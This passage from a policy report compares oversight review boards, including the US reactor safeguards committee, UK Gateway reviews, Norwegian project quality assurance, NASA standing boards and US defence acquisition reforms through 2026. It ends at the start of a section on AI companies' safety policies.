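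Cost growth is a poor measure of drift, however, because a board can give detailed orders without affecting it. If OSD makes a service add a missile to a vehicle before the development decision, the missile's cost is already in the starting estimate and does not count as growth. Detailed orders can also reduce growth, for example when an extra test finds a fault early, even though the board has taken over part of the manager's job. The 12 points for changes in capability are a better measure, but the figures do not separate changes that OSD ordered from those a service wanted.

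## Other ways to build a review board: reactors, public works and space missions

The Council and the Board that replaced it kept the same basic design through all these reforms. Their members held other powers over the programmes they reviewed, their staff worked all year, and neither had a date for disbanding. Four other review systems differ in one or more of these features. In all four, the advice does not bind the official who decides, although it can be hard to refuse.

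| | US reactor committee, 1957 | UK Gateway reviews, about 2000 | Norway's quality assurance, 2000 | NASA's standing review boards, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes it | Congress created it, and the nuclear regulator appoints the members | A central government unit | The Ministry of Finance, which hires a firm | Senior officials, including the decision authority |
| What it may ask about | Reactor safety and proposed safety standards | Readiness for the next stage | The choice of project, then its cost and plan | Six standard criteria, within written terms of reference |
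| Who receives its advice | The regulator's commissioners | The project's responsible owner, and now others | The ministries concerned | The decision authority, through councils of managers |
| When it disbands | It is permanent | After each review | When the firm delivers its report | When the mission is ready to operate |

### Reactor advice that the public can read

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (the reactor committee, or ACRS) got its legal status because of a dispute over secret advice. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, trace the dispute to January 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee was then an internal group at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The committee reported that there was too little information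 to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public.

The Commission refused to give the report to Michigan's governor. It offered its congressional oversight committee a copy, but only in confidence, and the committee declined. In August the Commission conditionally approved construction by three votes to one. The company had to resolve the safety concerns before it could get an operating licence.

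Congress responded with a 1957 law that required the Commission to obtain the reactor committee's advice but did not make that advice binding. The committee had to review every application for a commercial power reactor, and its report became part of the public record unless it contained classified material. The Commission had objected that publication would discourage candid advice, but congressional staff thought experts were unlikely to change their findings just because the public could read them. OSD later made the same objection as the Commission when it refused to keep minutes of Council meetings.

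Later reports support the staff's view. In 1959 the committee wrote that a new type of reactor at Piqua, Ohio, would need a more substantial containment system before the committee could consider it free of undue public hazard. The applicant agreed to install one.

The committee still became too involved despite publication. The Commission interpreted the 1957 law as also requiring a review of every amendment to a permit or licence. By 1961 congressional staff had found that applicants were satisfying the Commission's staff and then presenting the same material to the committee. The committee had something close to a veto, because it sometimes attached conditions to its approval and the application could not proceed until the applicant had convinced both the committee and a hearing examiner that the conditions were met.

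Everyone agreed that the committee should review fewer amendments, but they disagreed about who should choose which ones it reviewed. Frank Gifford, its chairman, wanted to see every substantial change but not to check changes "down to the thread of every nut and bolt". William Kennedy, a lawyer for the reactor maker General Electric, argued that the committee should choose its own reviews, because it would be a weak check on the Commission's staff if the staff decided when to use it. In 1962 Congress let the Commission choose which amendments the committee would review, but kept the review of new applications compulsory.

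### How much reactor reviews delay a licence

The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975. It reads the NRC staff's draft safety evaluation, holds meetings, most of which are at least partly public, and publishes a report. If the committee recommends action, the staff publish a reply explaining what they will change or why they disagree. The commissioners settle any dispute. Unlike Packard's rules, this procedure gives the people receiving the advice an established way to reject it.

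In its report for the 2023 financial year, the committee said the NRC had carried out, or would carry out, about 85 per cent of its recommendations fully and the rest partly. So much agreement could be a sign of drift, but outsiders can check the published replies to see what "partly" meant in each case.

Critics have accused the committee of duplication since 1961. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, calls the reviews lengthy and often redundant. To test this, Bowen and colleagues measured the time between the staff's advanced draft and the committee's report. This interval averaged 2.4 months out of 45 for six early site permits, which approve a location, and 2.5 months out of 85 for eight combined construction and operating licences. For two recent construction permits, the whole process was much shorter and the interval took up a larger share of it, 13 and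 10 per cent.

These figures probably understate the burden because they leave out the time applicants and staff spent preparing, and any subcommittee meetings held before the draft was ready. One project in South Texas had 22 subcommittee meetings. But work done alongside the staff's review need not delay a licence, so the dates are good evidence that the committee does not cause most of the delay. Richard Meserve, a co-author of the study, is a former NRC chairman, so he may be sympathetic to the agency's procedures.

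The committee cost $5.4 million in the 2023 financial year and produced 22 reports, or about $245,000 each. Bowen and colleagues think the cost to applicants and NRC staff may be at least as large, but nobody publishes that figure.

The benefits vary greatly with the application. For five of the six early site permits, the committee recommended no action. For the sixth, at Grand Gulf in Mississippi, it asked the staff to be more explicit about explosions caused by transport accidents on the river, and the staff then requested more analysis from the applicant.

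The committee contributed more on new designs. It discussed NuScale's small reactor at 40 meetings between 2016 and 2020 and wrote 27 reports on it. It concluded that NuScale could build and operate the design safely, but listed several risks that it wanted to reassess. NuScale changed the design to address them in its next application. This record supports concentrating the committee's reviews on novel designs, though someone still has to decide which designs are novel.

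### The reactor committee in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC. The order calls for cutting the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum its legal duties require (Federal Register, 2025). It also directs the committee to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The order could not remove the committee's review of new reactor applications, because statute requires it.

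The NRC then exempted the licence renewal applications of two plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, from committee review. It had approved 89 renewals by July 2025, so few of the remaining applications are likely to involve new issues. Bowen and colleagues agree that routine renewals do not need automatic review, but they object to the NRC exempting itself from its own regulation instead of changing it.

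Congress has again been debating the choice it faced in 1962. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, a summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Diana Harshbarger, describes a version under which the committee would review an application only if the NRC decided it should. Harshbarger said the change would stop the committee from duplicating the NRC's work. Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) reports that Kathy Castor, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, supported the narrower focus but wanted the committee to stay free to raise issues itself. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited two problems the committee had found independently: a weakness in NuScale's cooling, and corrosion in another company's reactor design.

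The House had passed the bill by 9 November 2026. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*, the bill lets the advisory committee decline to review matters that do not merit its attention. This version sounds closer to Kennedy's 1962 proposal than to Harshbarger's original bill. Later that month, the Senate had still not acted on it.

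On 17 November, without waiting for Congress, the NRC published a rule limiting the committee to the reviews that the agency believes the law requires, unless the commissioners ask for more. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule would end the automatic referral of licence renewals to the committee and the committee's three-yearly reviews of safety research. The committee would also lose its power to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026.

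The rule also excludes off-site emergency planning from the committee's reviews. In 1966 the committee had warned that planners were paying too little attention to emergencies, which eventually led to minimum requirements for nuclear plants. A board with a fixed scope is less likely to drift, but also less likely to find a problem nobody asked about.

For now the committee continues to work with reduced numbers. In April 2026 it had nine members, out of a legal maximum of 15, and three of their terms were due to end in mid-2027 (Bailey, *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member*, 2026). In July it wrote to the NRC's chairman about a major rewrite of the licensing rules, after discussing the proposal with staff, partly in closed sessions. Greg Halnon, the committee's current chairman, has welcomed the November rule, calling it "reflective of our mission" (Newsroom America, *NRC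 Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

### British reviewers who leave after a few days

The UK's Office of Government Commerce, a central office for purchasing and projects, introduced Gateway reviews in about 2000. A small outside team reads the project's documents and interviews the people involved, usually over three to five days. The team then writes a report with a colour rating and recommendations, and leaves. Projects go through these reviews at several numbered gates, from the early business case to operation.

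The report goes to the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project's success, who decides what to do with it. The UK government's *Gate 3 review investment decision* describes the process as independent guidance on how best to make a project succeed. Reviewers leave when the review ends and cannot keep questioning the manager, so they lack much of the continuous contact through which OSD's staff influenced programmes.

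It also made the advice easy to ignore. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, criticised the system in 2010 because it had no formal mandate and only a weak connection to funding decisions. The reports were normally confidential, so outsiders could not easily apply pressure either. The government released two early reviews of its identity card programme only in 2009, after a long freedom-of-information dispute. In 2011 it created the Major Projects Authority, with a mandate from the prime minister to oversee the largest projects.

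Later changes sent the reviews to more people and gave them more force. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) succeeded that body and now arranges the reviews. NISTA tells review teams that they work on behalf of the accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office also see the outcome for the largest projects. The Treasury often requires a review before it approves a project.

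Under NISTA's *Assurance of Action Plan Guidance*, reviewers also return after a red rating to judge whether the project's response has significantly improved its chances of success. An owner may still decline a recommendation, but might then have to defend that choice to the reviewers, the accounting officer and the Treasury. The changes address the auditors' complaint by making advice harder to refuse, but they also move reviewers from advising projects towards directing them.

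NISTA develops infrastructure policy, supplies project expertise and arranges independent reviews. Its chief executive, Becky Wood, writes in *A more targeted approach* (2026) that its creation was an opportunity to bring strategy and delivery together. Individual reviewers may have no part in NISTA's other work, but a department could find it hard to tell a reviewer's suggestion from the wishes of an organisation that also advises ministers.

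In April 2026 the UK government greatly reduced the number of projects under central review. The Government Major Projects Portfolio, the list of projects that NISTA oversees, fell to 81 nationally significant projects, according to UK Construction Media. The government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026) still gave a total of 213 projects, costing £996.3 billion, on 1 May, but that figure probably describes the earlier list. Public Sector Executive reports that new entrants must support a top government priority and cost more than £1 billion over their lifetime, among other tests.

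Departments now arrange the reviews of projects outside the list. Infrastructure Intelligence's *Government's Major Projects Portfolio cut by more than half* adds that the Treasury will still examine spending on projects that need its approval. With fewer projects, NISTA should have more time for each, which could lead to better advice or only to more questions.

Over the latest reporting year, 42 projects left the portfolio, 26 of them after meeting their objectives, and seven closed early. Another 18 improved from amber to green. These results are encouraging, but they cannot show how much the reviews contributed. Projects also improve because their managers solve problems, and a rating can improve because a new team rates more leniently.

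### Norwegian reviewers who cannot take part in the work

Norway made its reviewers more independent of the projects. After a series of cost overruns, the Ministry of Finance began in 2000 to require an outside firm to check the cost estimate and management plan of each large state project before Parliament approved the money. In 2005 it added an earlier review, before the cabinet chose which kind of project to develop. In this review, a firm might compare a bridge with a tunnel or a better ferry service.

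The ministry selects firms under standing contracts, and a firm that reviews a project cannot then take work carrying it out. Without this rule, a reviewer might recommend extra analysis in the hope of being paid to do it. The firm reports to the Ministry of Finance and the ministry responsible for the project, and its task then ends. The cabinet and Parliament can disregard the report. The scheme originally covered projects above 500 million kroner, and the government later raised the general threshold to 1 billion.

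At the second review, the firm estimates a range of possible costs. Parliament usually sets the budget near the figure that the project has an 85 per cent chance of staying within. The agency doing the work gets a lower target, normally the figure it has an even chance of meeting. If those figures are 2.3 billion and 2 billion kroner, the ministry holds the 300 million difference as a reserve. The agency can manage the project freely within its target but must ask before using the reserve.

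Concept, a research programme on large public projects at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, found in an early count that roughly four in five of about 40 finished projects had stayed within the budget Parliament approved. If the estimates were perfectly calibrated, the expected share would be 85 per cent, or 34 projects out of 40. Even then, 32 or fewer would stay within budget about a quarter of the time by chance, so the result is consistent with good estimates.

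This record is better than large public projects usually achieve, but it does not prove that the reviews were the cause. The budget includes a reserve, so staying within it is easier than meeting an ordinary estimate. Concept had no similar unreviewed projects to compare them with, and the Ministry of Finance, which runs the scheme, also pays for the research.

The count also leaves out early cost increases. Concept's researchers have found that the estimated costs of road projects often rise well before Parliament approves the projects. If a road's estimate grows from 1 billion to 2 billion kroner during planning and the road then costs 1.9 billion to build, it counts as a success. The earlier review should help, but by then local people may already strongly want a particular project.

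### NASA boards that stay for years

NASA's review boards do most of the things that the other designs avoid. Because the same board may follow a mission for many years, NASA relies on rules to keep it independent. The officials who convene a board approve written terms of reference that set out its scope, schedule and deliverables. Members must be outside the project's chain of command and free of conflicts of interest.

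The argument for a standing board is that its members remember what the project promised at the last gate, which OSD officials often could not because they served for short periods. Members who remember can ask fewer questions and notice when a risk disappears from the list although nobody has dealt with it.

Familiarity can also weaken a board's judgment. Members may hesitate to fail a design they helped to shape, and over the years they may come to like and trust the engineers, or identify with the mission. None of this breaks the terms of reference. A conflict-of-interest form can reveal a member's shares in a contractor, but not their attachment to the mission.

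The reactor committee still listed unresolved risks after four years of meetings on NuScale, so long contact does not always make reviewers lenient. But the committee published its reports and had many other reactors to consider, while a NASA board follows a single mission and does much of its work in private.

NASA sometimes brings in new reviewers for a large mission. In 2023 it appointed a separate panel to examine Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring rocks back from Mars. The panel found almost no chance that the mission would meet its planned launch dates and estimated its cost at $8 billion to $11 billion. The appointment suggests that NASA sees value in a second opinion from people with no earlier advice to defend. It does not show that the regular reviewers had lost their independence, because the panel began after serious problems had appeared.

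Replacing board members gradually would be a reasonable compromise. If NASA replaced two members of a ten-person board at random after each review, about three of the original ten would remain after five rounds. The board would keep some memory of the project, but most of its members would not be judging the results of their own early advice.

Published figures on NASA's costs and delays cannot settle the question, because they reflect new technology, annual budgets and the quality of the original estimates as well as the boards' work. A better test would be to give a new panel the same evidence as a standing board on several missions, before either had announced its ratings, and then compare those ratings.

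### Which features have evidence behind them

Norway has the most useful numbers, but they cover its whole scheme, which combines two fixed reviews, outside firms, a size limit and a budget with a reserve. Nobody has separated the effect of the reviewers from that of the reserve. As with the Council, cost results are also a poor measure of drift.

The evidence for publishing advice comes from case histories. The reactor committee continued to criticise designs after its advice became public in 1957, which weakens the argument that reviewers need secrecy to be frank. Publication did not stop the committee from imposing conditions, but it does leave a record that others can check, which the Council's meetings do not.

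The same history gives some support for fixing a board's scope. When the law seemed to require a review of every amendment, the committee's work expanded to include minor changes, and Congress had to narrow it. But the limit has to cover the conditions a board sets and the follow-up questions it asks, as well as which applications it reviews. Otherwise, a board with only one project to review could still use them to direct it in detail.

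Minimum size limits reduce the number of reviews. Carlucci's higher cost thresholds shortened the Council's list, and the UK's new tests have shrunk its portfolio. It is not known whether the limits improve the remaining reviews. Cost is also a crude guide to where advice is useful, since a billion-pound road may raise fewer new questions than a small experimental reactor.

The case for temporary membership rests mainly on the reasoning that a reviewer who leaves has fewer chances to direct the work and less earlier advice to defend. The little evidence available suggests that boards lose useful knowledge when members leave. The reactor committee's subcommittees spent about 53 hours on Hermes, a test reactor designed by Kairos Power, but only 19 on a second project using the same type of reactor. Some of the reduction may have come from better applications and more experienced NRC staff,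 who also finished their evaluation much faster the second time.

Naming one recipient for the board's advice is also sensible, though it has not been tested directly. Like the Packard Commission's short chain of command, it makes clear to a manager whose instructions count. The UK began with one recipient, then added others because the first could ignore the advice. A government might keep instructions clear and make advice harder to ignore by sending copies to several officials but letting only one of them require the manager to act.

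Auditors could use the UK's April 2026 changes to test some of these ideas. Projects just above and just below the £1 billion limit should be fairly similar, but NISTA will arrange reviews for some and departments for the rest. Auditors could count the recommendations each group receives, how often owners decline them, and what happens to cost and schedule afterwards. They would need to start recording refusals now, because there is almost no record when an owner quietly follows unwanted advice.

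## Delegation and dismantling of defence reviews, 2015 to 2026

By 2014 a service that wanted approval for a major weapon had to meet up to 49 information requirements, whereas Packard had asked for one paper of at most 20 pages. Congress and the department had added many of these requirements in response to real problems, such as poor cost estimates or immature technology. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) was the first to add up their combined burden, shortly before Congress began moving decisions from OSD to the services.

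### The price of a milestone

GAO surveyed 24 programme managers who had completed a development or production milestone since 2010. Their programmes had taken more than two years on average to complete the documents. The managers' offices had spent an average of 5,600 staff days writing them, roughly the work of 12 people for two years. That average excludes the hours spent by reviewers above the managers, who had no record of them.

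Review took about half of the time. Documents usually went up one level at a time, and each level could raise new questions. In an extreme case, up to 56 offices at eight levels could review an Air Force acquisition strategy, the overall plan for a programme, and some offices saw it more than once. An assessment of whether a weapon's technology was ready went through up to four levels, and this review took seven months on average.

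The managers thought that review added high value to only 10 per cent of the documents, moderate value to 61 per cent and less than moderate value to the remaining 29 per cent. The service officials above them gave similar answers. One of the three service acquisition executives and some senior OSD officials disagreed, and said that staff reviews made sure documents were complete before a senior official read them.

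Officials rated the documents more favourably than the reviews, and considered 24 of the 49 requirements highly valuable, including the acquisition strategy and the information on cost, technology and testing. The survey therefore supports removing levels of review more strongly than it supports removing evidence.

Almost all the managers GAO approached replied, but the sample was small, and GAO warned that it could not represent all major programmes. It also included only programmes that had completed a milestone review, so it left out any still stuck in preparation.

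OSD's head of systems engineering had issued guidance calling for short, specific engineering plans, but the audit found that one Navy programme's plan grew from 100 pages to 243 during review because staff kept asking for additions. Officials complained that nobody held these specialists responsible for the delay or expense their changes caused. In December 2013 the under secretary had reminded the department that staff outside the chain of command had only a "supporting or advisory role". The Packard Commission had created that chain in 1986 to settle the same point.

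Managers could request waivers for required documents, but a programme to upgrade the F-22 fighter requested 17 and received two. Several officials told GAO that it was often easier to write a document than to argue that nobody needed it.

### Faster decisions elsewhere

GAO compared this process with those of five companies: Boeing, Caterpillar, Cummins, Honda and Motorola Solutions. The companies wrote similar documents, but senior managers approved only the few that made the business case. One or two levels reviewed a project, and a decision took a few weeks to a few months. At Motorola Solutions, the decision makers received the papers about a week in advance and raised their concerns privately. The meeting then lasted about half an hour.

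Some classified weapons programmes needed only about two months. Their managers reported to a programme executive officer, who reported directly to a board of directors. The board included the under secretary and the service's secretary, military chief and acquisition executive. Unlike the Council, it made the decision itself, normally by unanimous agreement. Its members therefore shared responsibility for any delay their questions caused, whereas the specialists who lengthened the Navy's engineering plan did not.

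These comparisons favour short reviews partly because GAO selected the companies for their success. The companies also usually developed a product in under five years, compared with 10 to 15 for a weapon. A company loses sales when a product is late, so its managers have their own reasons to report trouble early. Two of the companies had tried closer inspection after failures but abandoned it because it made relations adversarial and slowed the work.

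GAO's historical example, the F-16 fighter, is also only limited evidence that fewer levels of review help a programme. Officials often credited the aircraft's success in the 1970s partly to its few levels of review, but according to Acker's evaluation, the F-16's director spent about six months preparing for a production review in 1977. The Air Force had also planned a cheap aircraft that it could improve in small steps, which would have helped under any system of review.

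The department had already tried to copy the leaner approach. In 2013 the under secretary asked each service to nominate one programme for a trial, but no trial had started by October 2014. He also asked the services which programmes they could take over as decision authority. They proposed 18, and he gave them authority over five.

### Congress moves the decision

Congress then made delegation the default in the defence act for the 2016 financial year. The service's own acquisition executive became the decision authority for each major programme that started after 1 October 2016. The Secretary could choose someone else only in certain circumstances, such as when a programme was critical to several agencies. The figures below come from the 2015 audit and GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2019).

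| Who decided at milestones | December 2014 | March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| OSD | 38 programmes | 9 programmes |
| The services | 40 programmes | 80 programmes |

The new law directly covered only six of the 80 programmes. OSD gave up about 20 others after its own review, and it had long handed programmes over once they entered production. The nine it kept, including the F-35 fighter and a new ground control system for GPS satellites, were mostly risky, shared between services or well over budget.

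After the decision was delegated, it remained unclear how far OSD could go in advising on it. The under secretary kept an advisory role in all 80 programmes and told GAO that she could intervene when she thought it necessary. The defence act for 2017 had also given OSD new work. It required an assessment of each new programme's technical risks before every milestone, and the department had to set goals for the programme's cost, performance and delivery date before spending money on development.

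Officials in all three military departments complained that the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) was overreaching and creating new procedures that would slow programmes down again. The Government Accountability Office criticised the Defense Department's leaders for failing to set out who was responsible for what, but it did not judge each complaint. A service executive could now legally reject OSD's advice on most programmes, but a service might hesitate to do so because other OSD offices still prepared the budget and many of the independent cost estimates.

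OSD also kept most of its reviewers. Congress split the under secretary's office into two, which together had 516 posts in February 2018 and planned to have 436 by September 2020. That was a cut of about 15 per cent, while the number of programmes OSD decided on had fallen by three-quarters. The two offices had many other duties, so they were not necessarily overstaffed, but the limited cut in posts helps to explain why the services noticed so little relief.

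### A fast pathway acquires a board

The 2016 act also created the middle tier of acquisition, a faster pathway for weapons that a service could prototype or field within five years. A rapid prototyping programme had to produce something troops could use, at least in small numbers. A rapid fielding programme had to use proven technology and start production within six months. Both kinds of programme were largely exempt from the ordinary rules on milestones and requirements.

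The law set no cost limit for the pathway, although its name suggests medium-sized projects. By March 2019 the services had started 35 unclassified programmes on it, ranging from a $30 million rocket motor to an Army combat vehicle costing billions. About half were expensive enough to have counted as major programmes under the ordinary rules.

Many began with little evidence behind them. OSD should have issued guidance by May 2016, but the services objected that its drafts were too burdensome. It finally issued broad interim rules in April 2018 and left each service to write the details. GAO examined nine programmes and found these items in place when they started:

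| Evidence at the start | Programmes, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Approved requirements | 6 |
| Assessment of both schedule and technology risks | 4 |
| Approved acquisition strategy | 1 |
| Cost estimate checked by the service's independent cost agency | 1 |

The missing cost checks are the most worrying, because McNicol traced more than half of the cost growth in one group of programmes to unrealistic initial estimates. A five-year programme may not need 49 documents, but its decision authority still has to know whether the work can realistically be finished in that time.

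OSD resumed reviewing programmes on the fast pathway in stages. In October 2018 it introduced monthly oversight meetings and quarterly data reports, although programmes still did not need its approval. In December 2019 the department began requiring the under secretary's written approval for any programme large enough to count as major. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* (2019) set up an advisory board to consider each request for approval.

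The under secretary chaired the new board, as she did the Defense Acquisition Board, which had replaced the Council in 1987. The official who received the advice therefore again led the discussion. The new board's members were the services' acquisition executives, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the heads of OSD's research, cost, testing and finance offices.

In other ways the department had learned from earlier boards. Under the instruction, the board's main question was whether a large programme belonged on the fast pathway. Once the programme was on it, the service's executive normally made the decisions. A large prototyping programme had to supply four documents and a fielding programme five. OSD also had to consult formally before adding any data requirement that would burden the services, unless the data were required by law.

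Congress had created the pathway to avoid OSD's procedures, but only about four years later its largest programmes needed OSD's permission to use it. The department changed the rules openly, so the board's creation was a deliberate return to review rather than drift.

By November 2025 there were complaints that the pathway had slowed. *Bridging the Gap Between Authority and Execution* (2025), from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advises the government, recommended streamlining it "to restore its effectiveness". The department blamed delays on senior officials' limited time and multiple layers of staff review, but published no figures to support this. The board may have caused only a small part of the delay.

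### The council that validated requirements

Before a service could develop most major weapons, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council also had to validate, or formally accept, the service's statement of what the weapon had to do. The council was a group of senior officers led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It did not manage programmes or choose contractors, but its power to validate requirements gave it control of a separate approval gate.

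The officers had good reason to be involved, because an Army radar that cannot send data to an Air Force missile may be useless in a joint operation, and neither service has much incentive to pay for the connection. But a requirement can easily turn into a design, for example if it lists a radar's frequencies and antenna sizes instead of the range at which the radar must detect an aircraft. In 2026 GAO still named overly prescriptive requirements as a cause of delay.

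Middle-tier programmes did not have to go through the joint requirements process. DAU's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, guidance from the department's training university, explains that a service could start one without waiting for a joint decision. If the Joint Staff then saw a problem with how the weapon would work with others, it could approach the service's requirements officials or raise the matter through its seat on the middle-tier board. The Joint Staff had lost a veto but could still give advice, which seems sensible as long as the service could decline the advice.

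In 2025 the department made a similar change for all weapons. It abolished the joint requirements process and created a Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board to direct money towards joint solutions, according to JD Supra's legal summary *Department of War Launches Sweeping Realignment of Acquisition and Foreign Military Sales*. In the defence act for 2026, Congress moved to remove the council's power to validate requirements.

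Services no longer have to wait for a council of officers to accept each document, which removes one source of delay. The new board may still have considerable influence because it helps decide which projects receive money. Services could once argue with the council over the wording of a requirement, but they may find it harder to argue with a board that can fund a different project.

### The overhaul of 2025

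President Trump ordered a broader reform of defence buying in April 2025. The Department of Defense, by then also calling itself the Department of War, responded in November with its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. Congress added changes in the 2026 act. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes the main duty the act imposes as providing the forces with what they need quickly and as cost-effectively as practicable. The act also requires the department to put users' needs first and to check its work through experiments and direct contact with users.

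The strategy's most important change is a new post, the portfolio acquisition executive, who runs a group of related programmes. Each executive is supposed to have more freedom to move money between programmes and change requirements, and to supervise the contracting, testing and engineering staff directly. For example, if a missile falls a year behind, an executive responsible for both the missile and the radar that guides it could accept a shorter range, or spend more on the radar to make up for the missile's weaknesses. Previously, those choices could need agreement from separate requirements, budget and acquisition offices.

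The strategy also makes specialist engineers answer to programme leaders. It claims that the services had given the power to certify designs to too many people without enough expertise, and that this caused delays and overruns. The change should help managers who face unreasonable demands from these specialists. But it will also make it harder for an engineer to refuse to certify an unsafe design if the programme's leader is impatient to build it.

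In its strategy, the department announced that it would "eliminate" the middle-tier boards, but a board will still meet if a problem needs senior officials to intervene, and only then. A digital system will collect data from every middle-tier programme and identify those with worrying costs, schedules or performance. Under the strategy, the Office of the Secretary of Defense is also to delegate approval of middle-tier programmes to the lowest level allowed.

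This is close to Packard's idea of managing by thresholds, but the strategy does not state how large a delay or overrun must be to justify a meeting. Without agreed figures, a reviewer with constant access to the data could nearly always find something worrying, especially if the system tracks many measures.

Configuration Steering Boards, which considered changes to a weapon's requirements, become Capability Trade Councils. Managers can make small changes themselves, and it is up to them to take a proposal to a council if it would break a threshold or needs wider discussion. But the department plans to give the councils a view of all major programmes and to write guidelines for smaller ones, so the councils could end up reviewing more programmes than the boards they replace.

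JD Supra reports that every remaining review must be justified by how it speeds up delivery. This test should expose reviews that only repeat earlier ones. It is a poor test of a gate, though, because a review that stops the department from buying 500 faulty missiles is useful even if it doesn't speed up delivery.

### Fewer independent testers

The reforms also reduced the department's ability to find such faults. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, part of OSD, independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Auditors reported in 2026 that the department had cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, then partly restored it.

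The department argued that the office had grown beyond its legal role and duplicated the work of others. Under the strategy, the services oversee testing for most programmes, and OSD concentrates on the most critical ones. The department also wants to spend more on test ranges and people who carry out tests, and less on people who supervise testing. If two offices had been checking the same test plan, removing one could save months without losing any evidence.

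The weakness in this argument is that the services want the weapons they are testing. Their testers may be as skilled as OSD's, but they work for an organisation that has committed money and reputation to the programme. An independent office can report bad results without defending the decision to buy.

The cuts reduced independent evidence as well as operational control. A test office can interfere in a programme, for example by insisting on a particular trial when another would do. But when it reports that a missile missed its target, it supplies evidence and leaves the decision to someone else. With less independent evidence, a decision authority depends more on what the programme manager reports, even if no board is telling the manager what to do.

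It is too early to know how the cuts have affected the quality of weapons. The clearest sign of harm would be an increase in serious faults that troops discover after production has started. That evidence will take years to appear, and auditors will need to compare programmes that kept independent oversight with similar ones that lost it.

### Slow programmes and immature technology

GAO's annual assessment of July 2026 covered 104 of the department's most expensive programmes, with a combined cost of more than $2.4 trillion. The expected time from the start of a major programme to its first usable weapons had risen to just over 12 years. This figure was probably too low, because it left out six programmes that had not set a new delivery date, and eight others had postponed tests or reviews without moving the delivery dates that depended on them.

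The reforms of 2025 cannot have caused most of this delay. A weapon that took 12 years and arrived in 2026 began in about 2014, before Congress moved milestone decisions to the services. The mix of programmes also changes from year to year, which affects the average. The figures show no obvious improvement from delegation by 2026, but many of the programmes had spent their early years under the old system.

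OSD's closer control had not guaranteed good results either. OSD was still the decision authority for the GPS ground control system in 2019. The programme had been in development for more than 13 years and had cost over $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition executive recommended cancelling it in late 2025. OSD had kept some of the hardest programmes for itself, so comparing its record directly with the services' would be unfair.

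GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes had entered the fast pathway between 2018 and 2025 with technology that was not ready. GAO measures readiness on a nine-level scale and normally expects level 7, at which a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of these programmes started with technology at level 3 or 4. Seven of the eight still on the pathway had technology that needed more development before troops could use it.

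The Army did not identify the critical technologies for the XM30, a new infantry vehicle, until seven years after the programme joined the pathway, and it then judged several of them immature. The Air Force's F-15EX fighter entered with its technology at readiness level 7 or above and reached full production within five years. One success does not prove that readiness was the reason, particularly since the F-15EX is a new version of an old aircraft, but the fast pathway was meant for programmes of this kind.

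These failures also began before the November 2025 strategy, so the decision to hold fewer board meetings did not cause them. The middle-tier board does not seem to have prevented them either. From the end of 2019, large programmes needed the under secretary's approval to enter the pathway, with advice from a board that included the heads of research and testing. Some of the 18 may have entered before then, but seven of them were among the programmes in the latest assessment.

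More likely, the board had no firm standard to apply. GAO found that department policy did not clearly require programmes to have mature technology before they entered. It recommended either adding that requirement or developing the immature parts separately, and the department agreed. Checking maturity at the gate would be better than holding regular meetings afterwards, because the decision authority could refuse an unready programme before its five years began.

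The reforms could still make the problem worse by letting more unready programmes through if approvals move to lower levels while the entry standard stays vague. The department planned to invest at least $49 billion in 23 large middle-tier programmes, including seven new ones. Most of the programmes in GAO's survey also reported workforce problems and were not refilling vacant posts. Auditors could check whether more unready programmes are getting through by comparing the technology of programmes that entered before and after November 2025.

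### Who will let the manager decide

Delegation from OSD does not necessarily give a programme manager more freedom, because the services have their own headquarters, staffs and reviews. These already took up much of a manager's time when the Council was operating. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, found that this part of the problem remained unresolved.

GAO compared each service's reform plans with the methods of leading companies. The plans ensured that the people affected by a decision could advise the portfolio manager, but did not fully give that manager the power to make trade-offs, such as accepting less performance in return for earlier delivery. GAO attributed this partly to hesitancy within the services about giving managers so much authority, and partly to the difficulty of joining requirements, budgets and acquisition after decades of running them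 separately.

The services' plans were not final, and GAO recommended adjustments. OSD was also rewriting its own procedures to focus on broad issues instead of individual weapons. If both sets of reforms go ahead as GAO described them, OSD will ask fewer questions about a missile's design, but its manager may still need permission from several offices in the Army, Navy or Air Force to change it.

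## Safety gates inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies introduced their first formal safety gates in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that set up a Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. METR, a research group that tests AI models, later listed twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies. But the companies still write their own rules and appoint most of the reviewers, and they can change both.

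### Four places for a gate

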